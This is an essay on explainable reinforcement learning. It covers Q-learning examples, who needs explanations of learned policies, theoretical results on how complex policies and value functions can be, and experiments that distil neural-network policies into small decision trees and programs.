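# Task complexity, learned policies and human understanding of AI

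## What a learned policy is and why its operators need to understand it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to shape the behaviour of large language models. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the program picks an action in each situation. The policy for a very small problem fits into a table that anyone can read, but in most systems of practical interest it is encoded in a large neural network through training rather than written by a person. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such systems understandable to people, including those who have to work with a system they did not build.

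### A robot that collects cans

A standard example comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A mobile robot collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The learning program, or agent, receives only the state of the battery, which is either high or low. In either state, the available actions are to send the robot to search for cans or to let it wait for someone to bring one. When the battery is low, the agent can also send the robot back to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3.

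The example also needs rules for how the battery level changes after each action, called the dynamics of the environment. Sutton and Barto write these rules as probabilities without giving them values. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one. Suppose also that a search that starts with a high battery leaves it high 70% of the time, and a search that starts with a low battery drains it completely 40% of the time.

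The agent's goal is the largest total reward over the long run, which can differ from the largest reward in the next step. Hence the value function: the total future reward an agent can expect from a state, or from an action taken in that state. For an action *a* in state *s*, under the best possible behaviour afterwards, it satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b),

where r is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, p is the probability of reaching each of them, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 the numbers above give these values:

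| Battery | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15.7 | 15.2 | not available |
| Low | 13.3 | 13.8 | 14.2 |

The best policy takes the largest entry in each row: search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low.

A programmer who knew all the probabilities could compute this table directly, but the agent doesn't know them and has to learn by trial and error. In Q-learning, a common method, the table starts with arbitrary numbers. After each step, the program moves one entry slightly towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the state just reached. Suppose the table already holds the values above, the robot searches on a low battery, and the battery runs flat. After the rescue the battery is high again, so the target is −3 plus 0.9 times 15.7, or about 11. If each correction covers a tenth of the gap, the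 entry for searching on a low battery drops from 13.3 to 13.1, and this change is the only record of the accident that the program keeps.

### Where the reason for an action goes

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives tables of this kind as a simple case of an interpretable policy, because with few states and actions a user can look up why the agent prefers an action. This is true only in a limited sense. The table shows that recharging beats searching on a low battery by 0.9, but not the rescue penalty or the risk of a flat battery that make searching the worse choice. If a search on a low battery ended in a rescue only 10% of the time, but each rescue carried a penalty of 10, the entry for that search would move from 13.3 to 13.7 and every other number would stay the same. The policy would not change either, although the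 reason for recharging would now be a rare rescue with a large penalty instead of a frequent one with a small penalty.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a general feature of the method. A trained agent records that one action is preferable to another, or has a higher value, but not why or how that came about. Delayed rewards add to the problem because the learning method passes a reward back to the states and actions that led to it, so an important action may bring no reward of its own. For example, the robot collects nothing on its way home to recharge.

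The reason is still available for the can-collecting robot, because its rewards and dynamics are written down and together fit on half a page. In most real tasks, nobody has written down the dynamics, and the rewards alone do not help people much. According to the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), earlier attempts to convey an agent's numerical rewards and costs directly overwhelmed people when policies and environments were complex.

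A table also becomes unworkable as the task grows. If the agent received a black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels instead of a battery reading, there would be 2^10,000 possible images, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and no table could have a row for each. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the state as input, passes it through layers of weighted sums, and outputs either a value or a probability for each action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the deep Q-network, or DQN, as a method that approximates the values in this way. Training still consists of many small corrections, but each correction now changes weights that all states share, so one experience can shift the values of many states at once. The trained network as a whole is the learned model, which contains the policy and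 often a value function.

The same scheme fits a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the reward is typically a score for the finished answer.

### The rent example

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, use apartment rents to show why a network is hard to read even though each operation in it is simple. Let x₁ be the area of an apartment and x₂ the number of bedrooms, and let a model predict the rent as

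y = 2.1x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 500.

Anyone can see that rent rises with area and starts from a base of 500. Now insert two hidden variables between the inputs and the output:

z₁ = 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 232

z₂ = 1.4x₁ + 2.8x₂ − 500

y′ = 0.2z₁ − 0.4z₂ − 125.

Multiplying out the second model gives y′ = −0.48x₁ − 0.96x₂ + 28.6, so the predicted rent falls as the apartment grows. The second model is therefore rather absurd and not equivalent to the first. A reader can easily read the three formulas without noticing this, which if anything strengthens the point that Druce and colleagues want to make.

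The example is limited because every step in it is linear. One line of school algebra therefore removes its two hidden variables and leaves a formula as readable as the original. The function was simple, and only the way the model was written down made it hard to read. This shortcut usually fails for neural networks, because they apply a nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero. They may also have thousands or millions of hidden variables. Even so, behaviour that has a long, unreadable description may also have a short one.

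Sometimes there is no general reason behind an agent's actions. Druce and colleagues trained a DQN agent on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent regularly finished all or most of the first level, and it would turn into a "side street" just before an enemy reached it, which looked like skilled evasion. But when the team tried to work out what it would have done if, for example, the enemy had not been there, they found no consistent answer. When they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited or moved the player elsewhere, the score collapsed. They concluded that the agent had memorised good actions for the situations it usually met, and compared it to an actor who leaves the room because that is in the script. Explaining the turns as attempts to avoid the enemy would have sounded right but been false. Other agents handled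 new situations better. In CoinRun, a game built to offer many variants of one task, the team found that a DQN agent trained on 10,000 variants coped with 80% of new ones, and an agent trained with PPO, another common method, coped with 90%.

### Developers, operators and affected people

How much this matters depends on who is asking. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying to whom, and they distinguish six roles. Creators build the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, executors make decisions informed by it, and decision-subjects are affected by those decisions. The other two roles are people whose data was used in training and people who audit or investigate the system. With a lender's credit model, the staff who deal with customers are the operators, the senior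 employees who set the business rules are the executors, and the applicant is the decision-subject. The roles are not always easy to assign. In a medical case, Tomsett and colleagues could not fully agree on whether the doctor or the patient is the executor. For agents that play, steer or advise, it is usually enough to distinguish the developer, the affected person and the operator, who uses or supervises the system in its task but did not build it.

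To find faults and improve performance, developers need access to a policy's internals and training data as well as explanations of single outputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still describes the opacity of learned policies as a critical limitation, partly because it hinders debugging and validation.

Operators have a narrower problem, and often less time for it. They must judge whether the system is doing well in the situation in front of them, and step in if it is not. The European Union's AI Act details this role for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14* of the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also remain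 aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. *Article 13* requires the developer to supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information for interpreting the output. These requirements are still mostly plans, as artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the earliest date on which Article 13 applies.

The affected person usually doesn't use the system, and wants to know why a decision was made and whether there are grounds to contest it. *Article 86* of the same Act gives people a right, for many high-risk uses, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A case under the EU's older data protection law shows how much this differs from what a developer would ask for. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The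 EU's Court of Justice, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how they were used. It suggested that telling the customer how different data would have changed the result could be suitable. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

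An explanation that helps one of these groups can worry another. An applicant would like to know how to get a better credit score, but, as Tomsett and colleagues note, the lender may worry that applicants who understand the model will game it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also separates the audiences for explanations. Its concept paper on machine learning covers explainability for development and after-the-fact analysis in one chapter and "operational explainability" in another, under human factors. The paper lists model complexity as one reason human comprehension is limited. EASA has since proposed an extended version that also covers reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

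### What explainable AI is meant to achieve

Researchers use the field's main terms inconsistently. Tomsett and colleagues define an explanation as the information a system provides about the cause of a decision, and explainability as the degree to which the system can provide it. They define interpretability as the degree to which a particular person gains and can use that information, along with whatever the system discloses about its workings. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to generate explanations and present them in a form that non-experts can understand, so that those people can eventually predict what the model will do. Both definitions of interpretability depend on the person receiving the explanation, but Puiutta and Veith found that methods in the field often neglect that person.

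The aim is for operators to actually understand an agent, not just feel that they do. Sequeira and Gervasio want people to know what an agent can do and where it fails, so that they delegate the right tasks to it and notice when it needs adjustment. Druce and colleagues, who worked within an explainable AI program run by the US defence research agency DARPA, describe the goal as making the most capable systems usable without reducing their performance.

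That goal rests on an argument that authors seldom write out in full. It has three premises:

1. Harder tasks need more complex learned models.
2. More complex models are harder for people to understand.
3. Explanations can restore enough understanding for operators to use such models well.

Puiutta and Veith state the second premise in almost these words and treat it as a trade-off between performance and transparency. The other premises are more often background assumptions.

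All three premises face serious objections, with different practical consequences. If the first is wrong and some hard tasks have small solutions, engineers could replace the network with a policy that people can read, and much of the need for explanation would disappear. Doubts about the second concern what "complex" and "understand" mean, and whether making a model smaller makes it easier to follow. The third matters most for human oversight, because an operator who still cannot tell a good output from a bad one after reading an explanation provides little protection.

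## How the rules of a task determine the complexity of the policy

The premise that harder tasks need more complex learned models has no definite meaning without a measure of difficulty. There are at least five possible measures: the number of variables in the state, the number of actions, the horizon (how many steps ahead a choice still matters), the complexity of the dynamics, and the complexity of the best behaviour. The premise is close to true by definition under the last measure. The other four are more useful because an engineer can often determine them from the task's rules before training, but under these the premise could be false.

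### Measures that come apart

Suppose the can-collecting robot also has a camera pointed at the street outside. The state now has thousands of variables and the dynamics include traffic and weather, but the best policy is still to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) notes more generally that some parts of the state can be arbitrarily hard to predict while the reward depends only on the others. Extra actions can be irrelevant too, for instance if the robot has a hundred buttons that all start the same search.

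A language model is the opposite case. Its dynamics are about as simple as possible, since each action only adds to the text, but the best next word may depend on the answer to a hard question in that text.

Theorists compare such cases exactly using representation complexity, the size of the smallest circuit, network or program of a given kind that computes a function. They can measure it separately for the dynamics, policy and value function of the same task. The result depends heavily on the kind chosen, and a function that is huge in one form can be tiny in another. Most of the theory comes from researchers asking whether an agent should learn the dynamics and plan with them, or learn a policy or value function directly.

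### A task with one state variable

Dong and colleagues constructed a task whose state is a single number s between 0 and 1, with two actions, 0 and 1. The discount factor γ gives an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps after which rewards stop counting for much. With γ = 0.9, H is 10. The dynamics are

action 0: s′ = 2s mod 1

action 1: s′ = 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1,

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The agent earns a reward of 1 on every step that starts with s at or above one half, and it pays a small fee, 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H), each time it takes action 1. Drawn as a graph, the dynamics of each action consist of at most three straight lines.

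The best policy is easier to see in binary. Doubling a binary fraction moves every digit one place to the left, and "mod 1" removes the digit that crosses the binary point. A number is at least one half exactly when its first digit is 1, so the agent earns a reward for every 1 that reaches the first place. Action 1 also adds a 1 in place H.

For example, if H = 4 and s = 0.6875 (0.10110 in binary), action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111. The extra 1 becomes the first digit after the point four steps after the decision, and the reward it earns then has a discounted value of γ⁴, or 0.32. This exceeds the penalty of 0.21 for action 1, so action 1 is better. If the fifth digit of s were 1, the shift would put a 1 in fourth place. Adding another 1 there would turn it into a 0 and carry a 1 to the left, and such a carry never gains enough reward to offset the penalty. The best policy is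 therefore to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s is 0.

For H = 4, the fifth digit changes every 1/32, so the policy divides the range from 0 to 1 into 32 intervals and alternates between the two actions from one interval to the next. In general there are 2^(H+1) intervals, which is 2,048 for γ = 0.9 and more than 10^30 for γ = 0.99.

The pieces come from applying the same rule repeatedly. The graph of 2s mod 1 has two rising lines, each covering the whole range from 0 to 1. When the rule is applied twice, each line contains a complete copy of the original graph, which makes four lines, and after k steps there are 2^k. The reward has a single jump at one half, but the reward k steps from now, as a function of the current state, repeats that jump once for every line. The value function adds up these increasingly fine patterns, and Dong and colleagues prove that in this task the sum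 is a fractal. One state variable is enough to produce this complexity, as long as the dynamics keep stretching small differences into large ones.

The number of pieces is a poor measure of how hard the policy is to state. A program can multiply s by 2^(H+1), drop the fraction and check whether the result is even. The policy is large only for representations made of straight segments, which include the standard neural network that replaces negative numbers with zero between layers. With a single number as input, such a network can produce at most d + 1 segments if it has one hidden layer of d units, and up to (d + 1)^H if it has H such layers. Dong and colleagues note that a network with about H layers could represent the value function, but they found a design of this kind hard to train on a small task.

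A simpler policy might still do nearly as well, and they address this too. Any piecewise-linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. No network of fixed depth and polynomial width can therefore reach 92% once H is large. ("Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power, such as H² or H³.)

This is a strong result, but a very crude policy earns most of the reward in the same task. If the agent always takes action 0, a 1 arrives at the front half the time and the agent never incurs the fee. With γ = 0.9, this policy earns an average total of 5.0, compared with 6.4 for the best policy (79%). For very long horizons, the share falls to about 73%. The enormous number of pieces therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the best policy's reward, and whether that quarter matters depends on the task.

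Dong and colleagues also checked whether complex policies occur outside a task designed for a proof. They generated 1,000 tasks with random dynamics of at most four pieces and a horizon of 10, and 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. With a second method, designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% had policies with more than 1,000 pieces. Complex policies evidently don't require a contrived task, though they were uncommon under plain random sampling.

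One of the generated tasks had an optimal policy with 765 pieces and a value function with about 40,000. A DQN agent with 16,384 hidden units did not get close to the best reward, even after a million training runs through the task. Its network had enough pieces for the policy but too few for the value function, which DQN has to learn. An agent that used learned dynamics to look three steps ahead before applying its value function came close to the best reward. It did not need to store the whole policy, because it worked out part of it at each step.

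### The parity task

Counting straight segments makes sense only for some functions. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) therefore uses Boolean circuits, which apply to anything a computer can store. A Boolean circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its size is the number of gates and inputs, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Zhu and colleagues ask which functions a circuit of constant depth can compute if its size grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

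Their simplest task starts with a string of n bits. Each action flips the bits at two chosen positions, or leaves the string unchanged if the positions are the same. The agent has n steps and earns a reward of 1 for each step that starts with the string at all zeros.

With four bits, suppose the string is 1010. Flipping the first and third bits gives 0000 in one move, and the agent can then stay there for the remaining three steps. From 1111 it needs two moves. From 1011 it can flip two of the ones and reach 0001, but it can never get to 0000. Flipping two ones lowers the number of ones by two, flipping two zeros raises it by two, and flipping one of each leaves it the same. An odd number of ones therefore stays odd forever. The value of each of the 16 states follows:

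| Number of ones | Number of states | Best total reward in 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 8 | 0 |

The rules need only small, shallow circuits. One circuit checks for the reward by testing whether every bit is zero. Another computes the next state by handling each bit separately, flipping it if exactly one of the two named positions matches its own. Neither circuit gets deeper as the string gets longer.

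The value function, by contrast, is above zero exactly when the number of ones is even, so any circuit that computes it also computes parity, which is whether a string has an even or odd number of ones. A circuit with one layer of AND gates and a final OR gate needs a separate AND gate for every even string, because an AND gate that ignored any bit would also accept an odd string. That takes 8 AND gates for 4 bits and more than 500,000 for 20 bits. A few more layers reduce the number of gates, but Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no constant number of layers makes it polynomial in the number of bits. Zhu and colleagues use this theorem to show that the value function has no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size.

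A good policy for the same task is to flip two ones, and to stay put when there are none left. If only one is left, the agent can't get the reward, so any action will do. This policy fits into a small, shallow circuit too, because finding the first two ones only requires checking, for each position that holds a one, whether at most one other comes before it. The agent can act optimally without knowing the parity. The example therefore shows a complex value function but doesn't support the claim that a hard task needs a complex policy.

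The size of the circuit is also a poor measure of how difficult the function is for a person. The rule "The reward is reachable if the number of ones is even" is short, and anyone who can count can apply it to a string of any length, though slowly. A small circuit can also compute the function if its depth can grow slightly with the length of the string. It compares the bits in pairs, then compares the results in pairs, and so on, which for 20 bits takes 19 comparisons in five rounds.

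Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a wider family of tasks in which a counter moves through the positions of a string and the agent may flip the bit at the counter. The value depends on how many bits still differ from a target, so computing it requires counting, as parity does, and shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates count badly. However, neural networks count easily because their units add up their inputs. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that networks with a constant number of layers and polynomial size can represent the dynamics, the policy and the value function of this whole family. The same is true of the parity task, where one hidden layer of about n units is enough. The parity example is therefore a rather weak argument about deep reinforcement learning.

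### Tasks built from 3-SAT and circuits

Feng and Zhong wanted a gap that neural networks could not close so easily, and they also wanted to separate the policy from the value function. Their first task uses 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it. For example:

(u₁ or u₂ or not u₃) and (not u₁ or u₂ or u₃) and (not u₁ or not u₂ or not u₃).

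Making u₂ true and the others false satisfies all three conditions. The problem is to decide whether such an assignment exists. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but n variables have 2^n possible assignments, and no known method finds a satisfying one quickly for every formula. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

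In the task, the state holds a 3-SAT formula with n variables and n clauses, a current assignment and a step counter. The agent has two actions. On the first step it either gives up, which guarantees a reward of 0.5 at the end, or goes on. If it goes on, it sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 if the final assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The dynamics only write one bit and advance the counter, and small constant-depth circuits can compute both the dynamics and the reward. But going on is the best first action exactly when the formula has a solution. Computing the best policy would therefore solve 3-SAT, so computing the policy and computing the value function are both NP-complete.

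The state in the second task includes a Boolean circuit with n nodes, whose values are all unknown at first. Each action picks a node and computes its value if the node's inputs are known. The agent earns a reward on each step that starts with the output node equal to 1. Suppose node 1 is fixed at 1, node 2 is fixed at 0, node 3 is "node 1 AND node 2", and node 4, the output, is "NOT node 3". Computing the nodes in order gives 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent gets its reward.

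The best policy for every circuit is to pick a node that is still unknown and whose inputs are known. A shallow circuit can compute this policy. But the value of the starting state depends on whether the output will be 1, and finding that out requires evaluating the whole circuit. This problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and most theorists believe that no amount of parallel work makes it fast. So an agent can act perfectly by following a simple rule even though predicting whether it will succeed is hard. An operator who wants to know in advance how a run will end needs the value, which a readable policy would not supply.

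Feng and Zhong derive a "potential hierarchy" from these tasks, in which the dynamics are easiest to represent, the policy comes next and the value function is hardest. The robot with a view of the street is an exception, because its dynamics are complicated and its policy is trivial. The ordering of policy and value function holds more generally, because anyone who has the value of every action can get the policy by picking the action with the largest value. Dong and colleagues note that with two actions, the policy has at most twice as many pieces as the value function.

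Side by side, the constructed tasks show how badly the simple measures predict the complexity of a policy:

| Task | State | Actions | Horizon | Dynamics | Best policy | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | one number | 2 | about H | at most 3 pieces | 2^(H+1) pieces | fractal |
| Parity | n bits | n² | n | small shallow circuit | small shallow circuit | no small shallow circuit |
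| 3-SAT | formula, n bits, counter | 2 | n + 2 | small shallow circuit | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit value | circuit and values of n nodes | n | n + 1 | small shallow circuit | small shallow circuit | P-complete |

The tasks with the fewest actions have the most complex policies. A long horizon makes a complex policy possible, because on the last step the value function is just the reward. But a long horizon doesn't guarantee a complex policy, since the parity and circuit-value tasks have long horizons and simple policies.

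If the dynamics and the reward of a task have short descriptions, so does an optimal policy. A short program can simulate every sequence of actions and take the first step of the best one. This works for any task with a finite number of steps and actions, and the program hardly gets longer as the task grows. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, therefore stays low even in the 3-SAT task. But the program is slow, because with two actions and n steps it has to try 2^n sequences. A large network that stores good actions saves that time. Some of the complexity of learned policies may come from this saving, in which case a short description of the policy would exist but be too slow to use.

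### How much depends on P versus NP

The proof that computing the best policy in the 3-SAT task is NP-complete requires no unproved assumptions. The further claim that no network with a constant number of layers and polynomial size can represent this policy depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NP, which would follow from the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP. For the circuit-value task, Feng and Zhong need the related assumption that TC⁰ ≠ P.

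These assumptions still stand, although OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, in October 2026. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial, so it leaves P ≠ NP open. It also has no practical effect on 3-SAT, because, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it still amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow (2026) had judged in *Open No More* that the hundreds of results OpenAI released earlier that month brought P versus NP no closer to being settled. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% in November, when AI systems proved a related conjecture in algebra.

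### From constructed tasks to real ones

All of these theorems show that certain tasks exist, but not how common they are among the tasks people care about. Experiments give some idea of this. Zhu and colleagues trained agents on five simulated robots, then fitted small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to the dynamics, the reward and the learned value function. The error was largest for the value function in all five cases. Feng and Zhong also fitted networks to the policy, using four robots, several network sizes and up to 300,000 samples. The errors matched their hierarchy every time: largest for the value function, smaller for the policy and smallest for the rules of the environment.

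The agreement is encouraging for the theory, but it is less direct evidence than it seems. Nobody knows the optimal policy for these robots, so the researchers used the policies their training algorithms produced, including any accidental complexity. The comparison may also unfairly favor the dynamics, because a simulated robot changes little in one short time step. A network that mostly copies its input can therefore predict the next state fairly well. A larger error at a fixed network size also does not mean that a somewhat bigger network would fail. Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic environment in which even a sufficiently large network could not represent the best value function, but found none among a simulated humanoid, a robot hand that turns a cube and several other standard tests.

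The other gap between theory and practice is the standard of performance. Apart from the 92% theorem, the results concern exactly optimal behaviour, which an operator seldom needs. In the 3-SAT task, an agent that always gives up without looking at the formula earns 0.5 every time. This is the best possible reward when the formula has no solution, and at least half of the best possible reward otherwise. Real problems are also often easier than the worst case. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that current tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems.

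Settling for less than the optimum does not always make a problem easy, however. The results that OpenAI released in October 2026 include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, as a consequence, for a whole range of optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find even an approximation slightly better than the one a standard method gives. This, too, is a statement about the worst case. A policy for a warehouse robot or a video game has to handle the situations that actually arise, and a fairly simple rule may handle nearly all of them well. No theorem settles how simple that rule can be for a given task, so researchers have to find out by shrinking trained policies and measuring how much performance they lose.

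## How small a policy can be and still do the task

A large network can hold a trivial policy. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with three common methods, including A2C. The A2C agent took the same action on all 173,506 recorded steps, so a one-line program could replace its network. The case is extreme, but it shows why the size of a trained network is poor evidence of how complex the task is. Engineers choose that size before training starts, and training does not shrink the network if the task is easy.

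To test whether harder tasks need more complex learned models, researchers should look for the smallest policy that still does each task. A single small policy that performs well proves that the task needs nothing larger. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the task needs a larger policy, because the search may have been poor.

Much of a game-playing network processes images and has little to do with choosing actions. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (2018) describes a system that first summarises the screen in a compact code, then uses a separate network of 6 to 18 neurons to pick an action from that code. It matched the best scores of the time on several games. *Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar result for a design that keeps the usual image layers and shrinks what follows them. Across 60 Atari games, a version with 8 hidden units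 and an added linear part was competitive with a standard layer of 512 units, although the tally counted near-ties as wins for the smaller network. Both designs still need a separate component to turn the screen into a list of numbers, so these results apply only to the decision rule.

### Distilling a network into a tree

A tiny neural network is still hard to read. Researchers who want a readable policy usually turn to distillation, in which they fit a surrogate policy to imitate a trained network. The surrogate is often a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the state variables in which every branch ends in a leaf that names an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER, which works as follows:

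1. The trained network, called the expert, plays the task, and the program records each state together with the expert's action.
2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these pairs.
3. The tree plays the task. Because it makes mistakes, it reaches states that the expert would have avoided.
4. The expert labels each of these new states with the action it would take there.
5. The program adds the new pairs to the old ones and fits another tree to the whole collection.

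The program repeats steps 3 to 5 many times (80 for the game Pong) and keeps the best tree. Without the relabelling, the tree would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

VIPER also takes into account that some mistakes cost more than others. When it draws examples for fitting the tree, it gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the value of following the expert and the minimum is over all actions a. The weight is the price of the worst possible mistake in that state. For the can-collecting robot, it is 15.7 − 15.2 = 0.5 when the battery is high and 14.2 − 13.3 = 0.9 when it is low. Low-battery states would therefore appear in the training data almost twice as often as their frequency alone would justify.

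Bastani and colleagues use a small constructed task to show why simple agreement with the expert is a bad target. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door near the left end leads to a prize of 30, and there is a prize of 29.5 at the right end. The expert walks left and takes the door. A policy that always goes left matches the expert everywhere except at the door, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right earns 29.5 but differs from the expert almost everywhere, so scoring by agreement would rank it below the policy that earns nothing.

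On Pong, the weighting made the trees far smaller. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 is perfect and 0 means that the two players are level:

| Pong score | Nodes with weighting | Nodes without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The same network thus produced trees that differed tenfold in size, depending only on how the researchers fitted them. The required standard also matters a lot, since the last point makes the weighted tree six times as large. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compared size with performance and found that even VIPER's trees are larger than necessary. A tree that imitates an expert can also be no better suited to the task than the expert's way of playing. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if a tree approximates the expert badly, the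 distilled policy performs badly. A quite different policy that fits into a small tree could still exist.

On other tasks, the trees differed greatly in size. For cart-pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, a tree with one test and two leaves earned a perfect score. For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network it imitated.

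### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled trained networks for 16 tasks into roughly 40,000 small policies of four classes: linear formulas, decision trees, "oblique" trees whose tests can combine several variables, and small neural networks. About 35,000 of the policies were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and only 400 for Atari games. On the control and robot tasks, surrogates trained only on the expert's own runs did worse than those trained with the relabelling step.

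Kohler and colleagues could not ask people to read 40,000 policies, so they measured two proxies for simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out from the policy itself what it will do. The first is the time a computer needs to make one decision, which approximates the effort of tracing that decision by hand. The second is the policy's size in bytes, which approximates the effort of reading all of it. A tree can be large and still decide quickly, because each decision follows a single branch. To make the comparison fair, the team first rewrote every policy as plain Python code with each operation spelled out.

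One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. With position p and velocity v, the code computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054.

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car rolling left at v = −0.03 gets the scores 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the policy pushes left. If the car rolls right at the same speed, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the policy pushes right. In most situations, the three formulas make the policy push the car in the direction it is already moving.

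Kohler and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict decision time and size from features of the task. The number of state variables was by far the best predictor, with 80.87% of the total importance for decision time and 35.52% for size. The number of actions accounted for about 2% or less for either. This seems to contradict the results from the constructed tasks, where the number of state variables barely predicted the complexity of the best policy.

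This is partly because a linear policy has one weight for each pair of state variable and action, so it needs 6 weights for MountainCar and 3,240 for the Atari game Seaquest, even if most of Seaquest's 180 variables are irrelevant. Small networks grow with the number of inputs in a similar way. With only 16 tasks, the statistical model could also use the number of variables to identify the task. The percentages show that policies built in these standard forms tend to be longer and slower for tasks with many variables, but they are weak evidence that the tasks require longer, slower policies.

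Fairly readable policies solved Pong, which had 20 state variables, and the half-cheetah, which had 17, but none of the small policies solved Seaquest. On LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward. On Pong, only the more readable policies solved the game. No class of policy was best on every task. A small neural network offered the best compromise between readability and reward on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong.

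Kohler and colleagues count the half-cheetah task as solved at a score of 3,000, a modest standard given that a good network can score almost 9,000. They set this threshold after lowering some official thresholds that they found too strict.

The failure on Seaquest has at least two possible causes. The game may need a large policy, or the search may have stopped too early. The largest trees had about 128 nodes, while Bastani and colleagues needed 769 for perfect play in Pong, a much simpler game. The study included only four Atari games, and the policies received lists of objects with positions, so they never had to interpret an image. No person read the results, so the readability scores depend entirely on the stand-ins.

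### Mazes and walking robots

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that a compact policy can be optimal for one family of tasks. In these tasks, an agent has to reach a goal in the fewest steps while avoiding k box-shaped obstacles in d-dimensional space. An optimal policy always fits into a decision tree whose depth, the largest number of tests for one decision, is at most of the order of log k + 2^d.

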